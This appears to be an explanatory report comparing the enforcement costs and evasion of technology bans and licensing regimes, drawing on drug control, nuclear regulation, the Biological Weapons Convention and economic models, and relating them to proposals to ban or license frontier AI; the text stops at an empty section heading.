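# The Cost of Enforcing Technology Bans and Licensing Regimes, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

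## What is the difference between banning a technology and licensing it?

Governments control dangerous technologies mainly through bans and licensing. A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity to everyone, with at most narrow exceptions. A licensing regime forbids the activity except to those whom an authority has approved in advance and can later suspend. Nearly all states ban biological weapons, and many ban human cloning and the sale of drugs such as heroin. They license the holding of nuclear materials, the manufacture of aircraft and the sale of medicines. Some of these rules have cost very little to enforce, while others have filled prisons or required large inspectorates, and the extent of evasion has also varied widely. This record is useful now because legislators in the United States and Britain are proposing bans, licences or both for the most capable artificial intelligence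 (AI).

### Where a licence turns into a ban

A licence requirement shuts out everyone who lacks a licence and puts duties on those who hold one. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission traced licensing to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence to transfer crown lands, and to an English statute of 1552, which required licences for alehouses. The 1552 statute also made alehouse keepers answerable for disorder among their customers.

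*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, reviewable by a court, to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. By that definition, every licensing regime includes a ban on acting without a licence. Someone who sells an unapproved medicine breaks a prohibition, as does someone who makes biological weapons, but only the medicine seller could have applied for permission.

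Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum between exempting an activity from permission and prohibiting it. General permits are close to exemption. The agency authorises a category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category may go ahead, sometimes after sending a notice, unless the agency objects. Specific permits are close to prohibition. Each applicant submits a detailed case, the agency assesses it and negotiates terms, and work may begin only after approval. In debates about dangerous technology, "licence" nearly always means a specific permit. A general permit that requires no application or notice is effectively an exemption, and a specific permit becomes a ban if no applicant can obtain it.

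A licence can become unobtainable because no one can meet its conditions, because the authority has too few staff to process applications, or because the rules do not exist yet. A US bill of September 2026 would create the last situation. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require the department's approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also ban "superintelligence" outright, which makes it a hybrid regime that bans some activities and licenses closely related ones. Accordingly, Roll Call's headline called the bill a ban, while Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described what is functionally a permit process.

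Bans also tend to become more like licensing regimes. Most have an exception for research or medicine, and an official then has to decide who qualifies, which amounts to licensing.

### Pathogens, morphine and reactors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, comes closest to a pure ban. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty prohibits agents and toxins only when their type or quantity has no peaceful justification, so the same culture of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons programme. Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The convention contains no licensing system, but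 Article IV obliges each state to take the national measures needed to prevent weapons work on its territory. Some states do this partly through a form of licensing, requiring laboratories to register before they handle the most dangerous pathogens.

Drug control mixes bans and licensing more evenly. The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, and its text, in the Pacific Islands Treaty Series (1961), is closer to a licensing system than its reputation suggests. It describes the medical use of narcotics as "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering", and Article 4 obliges states to limit production, trade and possession to medical and scientific purposes. The conventions of 1912 and 1925 already required a government licence at each stage of the supply chain, according to the legal history in the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. Under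 Article 2, a state must prohibit the most tightly controlled drugs, except for amounts used in research, if it judges that a ban would best protect public health. Article 22 of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) applies the same test to growing opium poppy, coca and cannabis.

American drug law uses the same kind of production quota to license a large morphine industry and to effectively ban heroin. Each year the government caps how much manufacturers may make of each drug in schedules I and II, the law's two most tightly controlled classes. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), the initial cap on morphine for sale is about 150,000 times the cap on heroin, although chemists can turn morphine into heroin with one common reagent.

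The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and bans every other member from making or acquiring one. Those other members keep the right to nuclear power, and in return they accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that no material has gone missing from reactors and fuel plants. National regulators, rather than the treaty, license reactors. The American regulator requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs, so the ban on weapons depends on the checks on the permitted activity.

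All of these regimes combine banning and licensing to some degree. A reasonable rule is to call a regime a ban if nobody can get lawful permission for the act the government most fears, and a licensing regime if somebody can. No authority issues permits for biological weapons or for selling heroin on the street, so both are bans. Nuclear technology is harder to classify. Weapons are banned for most states, but nearly all of the daily work of control consists of approving and inspecting people who hold nuclear material lawfully, so it makes more sense to treat nuclear materials as a licensing case when studying costs.

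A hybrid regime can also be evaded in two ways. A violator can work in secret from the start, or can obtain material lawfully and then move it into forbidden use, which regulators call diversion. There is little risk of diversion under a ban with no lawful trade alongside it.

### Four kinds of cost

Enforcement cost is what the state spends to find, prove and punish violations, including inspection and imprisonment. It appears in public budgets, so it is the easiest cost to look up and the one people quote most. Licensing regimes have this cost too. The Federal Communications Commission oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In the Brookings article, its former chairman described how it still sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for unlicensed stations. One such station consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn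 attic.

Compliance cost is what people and firms spend to obey a rule. Biber and Ruhl list paperwork, information gathering, legal fees and administrative charges, and the cost of waiting should be included too. Much of this cost is fixed, so it is hardest on small firms. Established firms also have an advantage because renewing a licence is easier than applying for the first time. A ban imposes little compliance cost on those it forbids to act, but those doing related, permitted work may spend a good deal. For example, a vaccine laboratory has to document its cultures, and a hospital pharmacy has to document its morphine. Where applicants' fees fund the regulator, the same money can appear as both public spending and compliance cost, and it should be counted only once.

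Buyers spend money in an illicit market, which also causes harm of its own through violence, poisoning and corruption. Because that spending is partly a transfer to sellers rather than a loss to society, adding it to the harm would overstate the total. It is better to report spending and harm separately.

Finally, restrictions prevent some lawful use, as when a treatment is never developed or a patient goes without pain relief. No budget records this loss, and any estimate depends on a guess about what people would have done under a different rule. For example, the US Drug Enforcement Administration received 5,044 public comments on its proposed drug quotas for 2026. Many came from people who said that they or others could not fill legitimate opioid prescriptions, and several warned that patients in pain would turn to illegal fentanyl. The agency replied that the federal list of drug shortages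 showed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone, the two painkillers most at issue. The comments cannot show how common the problem is, because they come only from people who chose to write. But they describe a plausible way that a tighter licence could push lawful users into the illicit market, which would add to the regime's other costs.

Against all of this stands the harm that the rule prevents. That is a separate estimate and usually a harder one.

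### Why cost needs a figure for evasion beside it

A ban or licensing rule costs little to enforce if the government hires no inspectors and prosecutes no one, so any comparison of the two has to include evasion as well as spending. Evasion means doing the forbidden or unlicensed thing while avoiding detection or punishment.

Suppose 100 firms would break a rule if nobody enforced it. One country spends $1 million a year and stops 20 of them, while another spends $10 million and stops 95. The first pays $50,000 for each violation it prevents and the second about $105,000, so the first looks more efficient. But it still has 80 violators, while the second has five. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one violator can do. Eighty pirate radio stations are a nuisance, but even five secret weapons programmes could be a catastrophe. The cost per violation prevented doesn't show how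 many violators remain, so enforcement cost and remaining violations have to be reported side by side.

Evasion is also hard to measure because officials mostly find violations where they look. A low count can mean that people obey or that nobody is watching, and a government that doubles its inspectors may record more offences even if behaviour has not changed. Surveys of drug users, testimony from defectors and discrepancies in inventories of nuclear material are better evidence than counts of arrests or seizures, because they do not depend on enforcement.

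### The six historical cases

The bans differ widely in what they forbid and whom they bind. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop, make or keep biological weapons. Many countries forbid cloning a human being, and some of them also forbid making cloned embryos for research. Drug laws forbid the non-medical trade in heroin, cocaine and many other substances, but the illicit market for them is still very large.

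Under licensing, national regulators approve who may hold uranium and plutonium, while international inspectors check the quantities. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. Medicines regulators allow a company to sell a drug only after laboratory research, clinical trials and an official review, and they continue to monitor its safety once it is on sale.

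### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. Developers train such a model by having computers adjust a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of text and other data. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Legislators have used it to set thresholds because it can be counted. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would, in Congress Docket's summary, class a system as advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Supporters of licensing want to keep the benefits of these models while an authority checks each one for danger. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license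 work above a certain scale and could withdraw the licence, and Mark and Scher take the regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for such approvals. Licensing assumes that some applicant could show a system to be safe, which supporters of a ban doubt. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders argued for a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across many fields, on the ground that company leaders themselves acknowledge losing control of the technology. More than 70 British parliamentarians have backed a similar ban, which their government opposes, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

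Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, complicate both bans and licensing, because an authority can suspend a developer's licence but cannot recall copies already on other people's computers. Writing for Brookings in 2024, the former communications chairman expected licensing to lead to "pirate AI", as it had led to pirate radio, with free models that would be weaker than the licensed ones but good enough for many purposes. If anything, such models would be harder to detect than pirate stations, because a station reveals its location whenever it broadcasts, while a model running on a private machine sends out no such signal.

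## When should a ban be cheaper to enforce than a licence?

A ban should be cheaper to enforce than a licence in one respect, because anyone who sees the banned activity has seen a violation and doesn't need to check whether the person doing it has a licence and is keeping to its conditions. But a ban gives suppliers no lawful way to stay in business, so those who carry on will spend money on hiding and the state will have to spend money on finding them. Economists have modelled both effects and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they had different activities in mind.

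### Sunday liquor and the cost of finding out

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that a ban can be easier to enforce than a tax. American "blue laws", for example, forbid shops to sell liquor on Sundays. A state could instead tax Sunday sales more heavily, so that people who especially wanted to buy on a Sunday could pay extra to do so. But shopkeepers could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through their books to catch them. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open.

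Their model compares a ban on a harmful activity with a tax equal to the harm. An official or private citizen who enforces the rule gains A from convicting a violator. A might be a promotion for an inspector or the end of a nuisance for a neighbour. Proving a violation in court costs c under either rule. Under a ban, finding the violation costs nothing, because the activity itself is the violation. Under the tax, the enforcer must first spend K to find out whether a firm has paid. The ban is therefore worth enforcing whenever A exceeds c, but the tax is worth enforcing only when A exceeds K + c.

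Only some firms gain more from the activity than society loses. Suppose that 40% of firms gain 10 from operating, the other 60% gain 2, and each firm that operates does harm of 6. Without enforcement, every firm operates, and average welfare per firm is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 − 6 = −0.8. An enforced ban closes every firm, so welfare is 0. An enforced tax of 6 drives out only the firms that gain 2, so welfare is 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6. These calculations leave out the enforcers' costs and rewards, as Glaeser and Shleifer do.

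Now let A be 5 and c be 2.

| Rule | Cost to find and prove a violation | Worth enforcing when A = 5? | Welfare per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | −0.8 |
| Ban | 0 + 2 = 2 | Yes | 0 |
| Tax, K = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | No | −0.8 |
| Tax, K = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes | 1.6 |

When K is 4, nobody investigates under the tax, so firms have no reason to pay and the tax achieves nothing. The ban closes firms that ought to stay open, but it is the better rule because it is the only one anyone will enforce. When K is 1, the tax is enforceable and is the better rule.

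Even then, a third of the firms that stay in business evade the tax. Enforcers would stop investigating if every firm paid, because they would never get a conviction, and they would investigate everyone if no firm paid. In equilibrium, an investigation just breaks even, so the share of evaders multiplied by (A − c) equals K. That share is K/(A − c), or 1/3 here. The working-paper text describes it as the share of firms that pay, but the break-even condition only makes sense if it is the share that evade.

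### How far the tax stands for a licence

Glaeser and Shleifer did not model a licence, but they remark that "most licenses look more like quantity restrictions than like taxes". They point out that a government can require firms to display a licence but would find it hard to design one that charges for each unit of harmful output.

Their remark fits the question of whether a firm has a licence at all. If taxi plates are hard to forge, an unlicensed taxi is about as easy to spot as a liquor shop open on a Sunday. The remark fits licence conditions less well, because someone has to check whether the firm meets them. A passer-by cannot tell whether a medicines factory follows its approved process. So K may be close to zero for the ban on unlicensed operation that every licensing regime contains, and high for the licence conditions. The tax in the model is a reasonable stand-in for those conditions.

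A licence differs from the model's tax in the harm that evaders can do. In the model, the firms that evade the tax are all high-benefit firms that ought to be operating, so their evasion costs the treasury money but does no additional damage. A licence holder that ignores safety conditions may do a great deal of damage. If we extend the published model so that each evader causes extra harm on top of the 6, then with K at 1 the licence loses its whole advantage over the ban once that extra harm reaches 12 per evader. With K at 2, two-thirds of the remaining firms evade, and the break-even point falls to 6. A licence whose conditions are hard to check can therefore do worse than a ban well before it becomes unenforceable.

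The assumption that violations of a ban cost nothing to find does not always hold. It holds for Sunday liquor sales because the shop is in plain view and no lawful activity looks the same. The cost depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell the permitted activity from the forbidden one. The ban on biological weapons does carry this cost, since an inspector who finds anthrax bacteria still has to establish what they are for.

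### Neighbours and competitors as enforcers

A ban has a further advantage when private citizens can enforce it. A passer-by can report a liquor shop that opens on a Sunday but cannot tell whether it has paid a Sunday tax. According to Glaeser and Shleifer, neighbours discover almost all violations of zoning law, because the building work disturbs them, and competitors enforce restrictions on hunting and fishing. The state then gets much of its detection free. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that a government with few capable officials might do best to write simple prohibitions and leave private parties to enforce them.

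Relying on neighbours to report violations works only if they can both see a violation and recognise it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives nuclear plants, drug factories and restaurant kitchens as places that the public cannot normally enter and often could not judge if it did, so public agencies have to do the checking. Replacing a licence with a ban would not allow neighbours to do it instead, because they cannot see into a secret laboratory any more than into a licensed one.

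A government could try to offset poor visibility by paying informers, which raises A. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that higher rewards increase the risk of false convictions and encourage enforcers to bring illegitimate cases. Shavell adds that people competing for bounties may search too hard, much as fishing crews overfish, because each ignores how their own search reduces the others' chances.

Simple bans have their own weakness, because people reorganise their business to stay just outside the wording. Glaeser and Shleifer note that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. The ban was still easy to enforce as written, but it no longer prevented what worried the government.

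### When the banned trade survives

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, object that Glaeser and Shleifer largely ignore how a government makes a ban work. The government has to find illegal production and punish the producers, and both are expensive for drugs. They argue that including punishment and suppliers' efforts to avoid it in the analysis often reverses the conclusion that a ban is cheaper than a tax. In the earlier example, if it costs 4 to find a hidden laboratory and 2 to prove the case, an enforcer who gains 5 will not enforce the ban either.

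Becker and colleagues start from the supplier's costs. Suppose a unit of some drug would cost 10 to make and deliver lawfully. Under a ban, the supplier spends another 10 on concealment, including the cost of operating without courts to enforce contracts. The police catch one unit in five, confiscate it and impose a punishment equivalent to a loss of 40. For every four units that reach buyers, the supplier therefore spends 100 making and concealing five, and loses another 40 to punishment. The four units must bring in 140, so competition sets the price at 35 each instead of 10.

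How far that price reduces consumption depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. Spending is price times quantity, and for small changes the percentage change in spending is the sum of the percentage changes in the two. If tougher enforcement raises suppliers' costs by some percentage, competition raises the price by the same percentage, and the quantity changes by e times that percentage. Adding them gives:

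change in spending = (1 + e) × rise in cost

Take a 20% rise in cost. If e is −0.5, the quantity falls by 10% and spending on the illicit good rises by 10%. If e is −1.5, the quantity falls by 30% and spending falls by 10%. (For a change as large as 20% the formula is only approximate. If the elasticity stayed constant, spending would rise by 9.5% in the first case and fall by 8.7% in the second.)

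In a competitive market without excess profits, suppliers' costs, including their losses from confiscation and punishment, equal what buyers spend. When demand is inelastic (e between 0 and −1), tougher enforcement therefore draws more resources into the illicit trade even as it reduces consumption. The state's costs rise too. Some are fixed, but the cost of catching and punishing suppliers depends on the volume of trade, which shrinks slowly when demand is inelastic. If demand is elastic enough, tougher enforcement can lower the state's total cost because there is much less trade left to police.

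Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs cluster around −0.5, although Becker and colleagues caution that the price data are poor and that demand for addictive goods responds more in the long run. At −0.5, removing one more unit from the market deprives users of something they value at its price and raises suppliers' total costs by the same amount. The harm that unit does to other people must therefore be more than twice what users are willing to pay for it for further enforcement to do more good than harm, even if policing were free.

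Becker and colleagues would rather tax lawful sales. Lawful suppliers can pay the tax and sell openly, so the state only has to make hidden production cost more than lawful production plus the tax. In the example above, lawful sellers would be cheaper than hidden ones at any tax below 25. If nobody then produces underground, the state pays only to keep the threat of detection credible. Chicago Booth, the business school where Becker and Murphy taught, illustrated the possible savings with a hypothetical $60 billion illicit market. In it, enforcement accounted for $45 billion of suppliers' costs, and the trade imposed another $45 billion on everyone else, for a total cost of $105 billion. A tax that produced the same price would reduce the total to $60 billion even if the government wasted all the revenue.

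A licence resembles this tax in giving suppliers a lawful option, but tests, paperwork and delay use up real resources, whereas a tax only transfers money. As with the tax, suppliers will hide if complying costs more than hiding. Zhang and Ogus (2005) argue in *Licensing Procedures in Developing Countries* that costly procedures push firms into unlicensed trade, which can grow large where enforcement is weak. They cite an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 unlicensed taxis in Beijing, alongside 67,000 licensed ones.

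The drug argument may not extend to other technologies, for two reasons. First, it assumes that legalising a good does not itself increase demand, and Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on this is unclear. Second, it fits harms that build up with total consumption. If a single buyer could do enormous damage, allowing the trade to continue at a higher price would be a poor substitute for stopping it.

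The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how violators respond to enforcement. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that once enforcers have a reason to act, the fine is high enough to close every firm. That is plausible for liquor shops, which cannot hide that they are open on a Sunday and whose customers can come back on Monday. Becker and colleagues assume that some suppliers carry on and charge more. They point to alcohol prohibition in the United States, when most lawful producers left the business and were replaced by others who were better at evading or bribing the police.

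### What a licence holder can lose

A supplier who breaks a ban can lose money, goods and liberty. Shavell observes that fines cost society the least because they only transfer money, but they cannot deter beyond what the offender can pay. After that, the state has to rely on prison, which is expensive. A licence holder can also lose the right to keep doing business.

Zhang and Ogus use a standard model of deterrence, in which a firm will break a rule if the gain exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by the cost of the punishment. If skipping a safety test saves a firm $10,000 and the chance of punishment is 5%, the punishment must cost the firm more than $200,000 to deter it. A firm with $50,000 in the bank could not pay such a fine, but if its licence were worth $300,000 in future profits, the threat of revocation would be enough. The state cannot use that threat against an unlicensed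 operator.

The state can also act earlier under a licence. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules with making people pay for harm afterwards, based on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. His later book chapter illustrates the problem of ability to pay with an act that gains someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state punishes only when harm occurs, it needs a sanction of more than 500 to deter the act. If it punishes the act every time, a sanction just over 50 is enough. This favours both bans and licences over waiting for an accident, particularly where the possible harm far exceeds the operator's assets.

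Another advantage of licensing is that applicants come forward, identify themselves and supply evidence. This moves some of the cost of finding out, K, from the state to the applicant. It becomes a compliance cost instead of an enforcement cost, but society still pays it. Zhang and Ogus argue that prior scrutiny is justified only if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million loss, the checks must cost less than $5,000. Applicants can also lie. When officials in Shenzhen, China, inspected 201 enterprises in 1998, they found that at least 130 had forged the certificate showing that they had enough capital to register.

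A licensing authority may also be able to reduce c if the law lets it impose penalties without a criminal trial. Ogus and Abbot (2002), in *Pollution and penalties*, predicted that British environment agencies would deter too little pollution because they relied almost entirely on prosecution, and recommended letting agencies impose fines themselves under a lower burden of proof. Data from the Flemish region of Belgium, which also relied mainly on criminal law until 2009, support their concern. Faure and Svatikova (2012), in *Criminal or administrative law to protect the environment?*, calculated that only about one in a hundred firms in violation would face detection and prosecution, and prosecutors dismissed 64% of the cases that the inspectorate sent them between 1998 and 2004. Criminal fines in the Ghent area averaged about €5,000 in the 1990s, which would put the expected penalty at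 roughly €50. Many firms comply anyway, so expected fines cannot be their only motive. But the Flemish figures show that a permit system enforced through criminal courts can lose much of the cost advantage of licensing.

In the first model, cutting the penalty cost c from 2 to 0.5 would make the conditional rule worth enforcing even with the checking cost K at 4, since the total cost of 4.5 is below the gain of 5. But the improvement would be modest, because 89% of the firms that stayed in business would still evade, so cheaper penalties cannot fully make up for conditions that are expensive to check.

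Revocation is often too severe to use. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Viewers and politicians would not tolerate that for an ordinary offence, so the station can ignore the threat. The book recommends an "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warning letters, civil fines, prosecution and suspension to revocation. Most cases should end near the bottom, because firms know what comes next. A ban with a single harsh penalty has the same problem as revocation, since juries may refuse to convict and police may decline to arrest if they think the punishment excessive.

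The book also describes how a working relationship between inspectors and staff can make violations easier to find. Braithwaite observed nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia and found that staff nearly always gave the inspectors a useful tip. Mine safety managers sometimes told inspectors where to look because head office had refused to pay for a repair. Inspectors learned less when they arrived looking like police. Employees of an illicit business can inform on it too, but they risk punishment for taking part at all.

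The evidence that strong sanctions reduce enforcement costs is weaker than the theory. In a survey of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, which included the power to close a business. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others. Some may have rarely used their powers because firms obeyed, and others because they were reluctant to confront an industry. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) qualified the claim that a tough final sanction encourages cooperation at lower levels of the enforcement pyramid, arguing that violence at the top can be counterproductive.

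Revocation also has no effect on someone who never applied for a licence, such as a pirate radio operator. A licensing authority may get more help finding such people than the police do under a ban, because licensed firms have a commercial reason to report rivals who avoid the cost of complying.

### Conditions for each instrument

A ban should be cheaper to enforce than a licence when outsiders can see the forbidden activity and distinguish it from lawful work, and when buyers can easily do without it or use something else. Few people will then find it worthwhile to hide the activity, and private citizens will report many of those who operate openly. The ban's advantage is greatest when the licence would have conditions that are costly to check. A ban can still be cheap despite strong demand if the activity is impossible to conceal, but strong demand makes the ban depend much more on enforcers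 staying ahead of suppliers' efforts to hide.

A licence should be cheaper to enforce than a ban when demand would support an illicit market and most suppliers would prefer to work lawfully. That preference will last only if complying costs less than hiding and the licence is valuable enough that its holder fears losing it. Inspectors also need licence conditions they can check at reasonable cost and penalties they can realistically use. Otherwise, the state pays for both a licensing office and the policing of a black market.

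Neither a ban nor a licence will be cheap to enforce if the activity is easy to hide, demand is strong and the licence's conditions are difficult to check. For moderate harms, a licence that brings most suppliers into the open is likely to cost less overall than a ban, even if some of them cheat. For catastrophic harms, a more expensive ban may be worth paying for, but only if it would leave fewer dangerous violators than a licence would.

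## Why have the bans on biological weapons and human cloning cost so little to enforce?

The bans on biological weapons and human cloning have cost very little to enforce, mainly because few people have wanted to do what they forbid and fewer have been able to. A ban on Sunday liquor sales is cheap to enforce because anyone can see an open shop, but violations of these two bans are easier to hide. A weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant, and a doctor would clone a person in a private clinic. The biological weapons ban has also been cheap because its members have never paid anyone to check whether they obey it. One of the states that negotiated it broke it for nearly two decades.

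### A treaty without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) must renounce biological weapons, destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use, and not help anyone else to get them. The convention has no organisation to check compliance, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit is an office in Geneva that organises meetings and collects paperwork. Members created it in 2006, 31 years after the treaty took effect, and agreed in 2022 to raise its staff from three to four.

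The Biological Weapons Convention costs just over $2.1 million a year, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). That is about $11,000 per member on average, and almost two-thirds of members pay less than $1,000. According to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), some members had not paid their share, and in March 2017 the American, British and Russian ambassadors warned other members that the available money would cover the staff of the convention's support unit only until the end of April.

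The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. At most 113 members, about 60%, have reported in a single year. Nobody audits the reports, and a state with a secret programme can leave it out.

A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Only Russia has used the complaint procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked for an investigation. The request failed, with only Russia and China voting in favour. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself.

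The $2.1 million therefore pays for diplomacy and almost no enforcement. Governments rely on their own intelligence agencies to find out whether others are cheating. Those agencies keep their spending on this secret, so the ban costs more to enforce than its budget shows, by an unknown amount.

### The Soviet programme

Britain's original draft of the treaty would have banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site checks. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final wording, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which was in breach of the treaty from 1975.

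The Soviet biological weapons programme was very large. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later put the total workforce at about 60,000, but that figure is uncertain because Biopreparat's managers did not have full access to the military side of the programme.

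Western governments got one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials soon suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no one had the power to demand a visit. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Most of what outsiders know about the programme came from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik's account showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Both countries' intelligence services were among the world's best funded, and they were concentrating on the Soviet Union as their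 main adversary.

The lack of inspections also made it harder for states to prove they were complying. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but in the late 1960s the US government had also run a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme is discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call this "a horrendous mistake". The campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, and there were no inspectors' reports to counter that belief.

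The breach may be continuing. Russia has never opened its three main military biological institutes to outsiders, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". The US State Department went further in its 2024 compliance report, concluding that both Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but it published too little of its evidence for outsiders to judge how strong that evidence is.

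### Iraq and the price of looking

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire required it to. By then it had made biological agents and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. The Security Council then sent a special commission with far more power than any ordinary inspectorate, including the right to visit any site at short notice.

Even so, the inspectors needed four years to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons. They visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, but Iraq presented the plant as a civilian factory and kept running it. The inspectors made progress by studying trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them in weapons only after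 Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected the next month. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

Intrusive inspection worked in this case, but it was slow and depended on a military defeat that left Iraq unable to refuse. It also did not settle the question for good. American officials partly justified the 2003 invasion by claiming that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but investigators later found none. The war had several causes, so it would be wrong to count its cost as a cost of the biological weapons ban. But a government that cannot tell whether a rival is complying may act on a false alarm, and the treaty's staff of four can do little to correct it.

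### Three decades of talks on verification

Verification is how an inspector or treaty partner checks that a state is keeping a rule. Members of the convention began studying verification options in 1991 and negotiating a binding protocol in the mid-1990s. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations of suspected breaches. According to estimates made during the talks, the new organisation would have had about 200 staff and cost about $30 million a year, around 14 times what the convention costs now.

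The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American negotiators argued that the visits would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The first objection had some force, because weapons work is hard to tell from legitimate work and an inspector may find nothing incriminating at a site that made weapons the month before. Supporters replied that inspections could help without catching every violation, because they would force a cheat to hide more and lie more consistently, and would give other states a lawful way to ask questions. Iraq's experience supports both sides, since Al Hakam stayed open through years of inspections, but Iraq eventually could not sustain its account of its imports.

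The present round of talks began after the 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, records that by the end of August 2026 delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft text in formal or informal sessions, but only on condition that they also agree on the rest. The group decides by consensus, and in recent sessions Russia and Iran had objected to the general direction, while the United States had raised questions about whether verification measures should be legally binding. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes another disagreement, over export controls, between states that want easier access to biological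 technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse sales.

The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. An Italian ambassador warned in August that if it fails, "the whole process risks imploding". Even success would not produce inspectors, because the draft proposes a further working group to discuss verification, and delegates are still arguing about whether anything that group designs could be binding.

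Even routine business has been difficult. The 2025 annual meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first, after Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). CBW Events (2025) noted before the meeting that members had not properly discussed the convention's budget since 2022. Because members decide by consensus, any one of them can easily keep enforcement weak.

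### What the chemical weapons inspectorate adds

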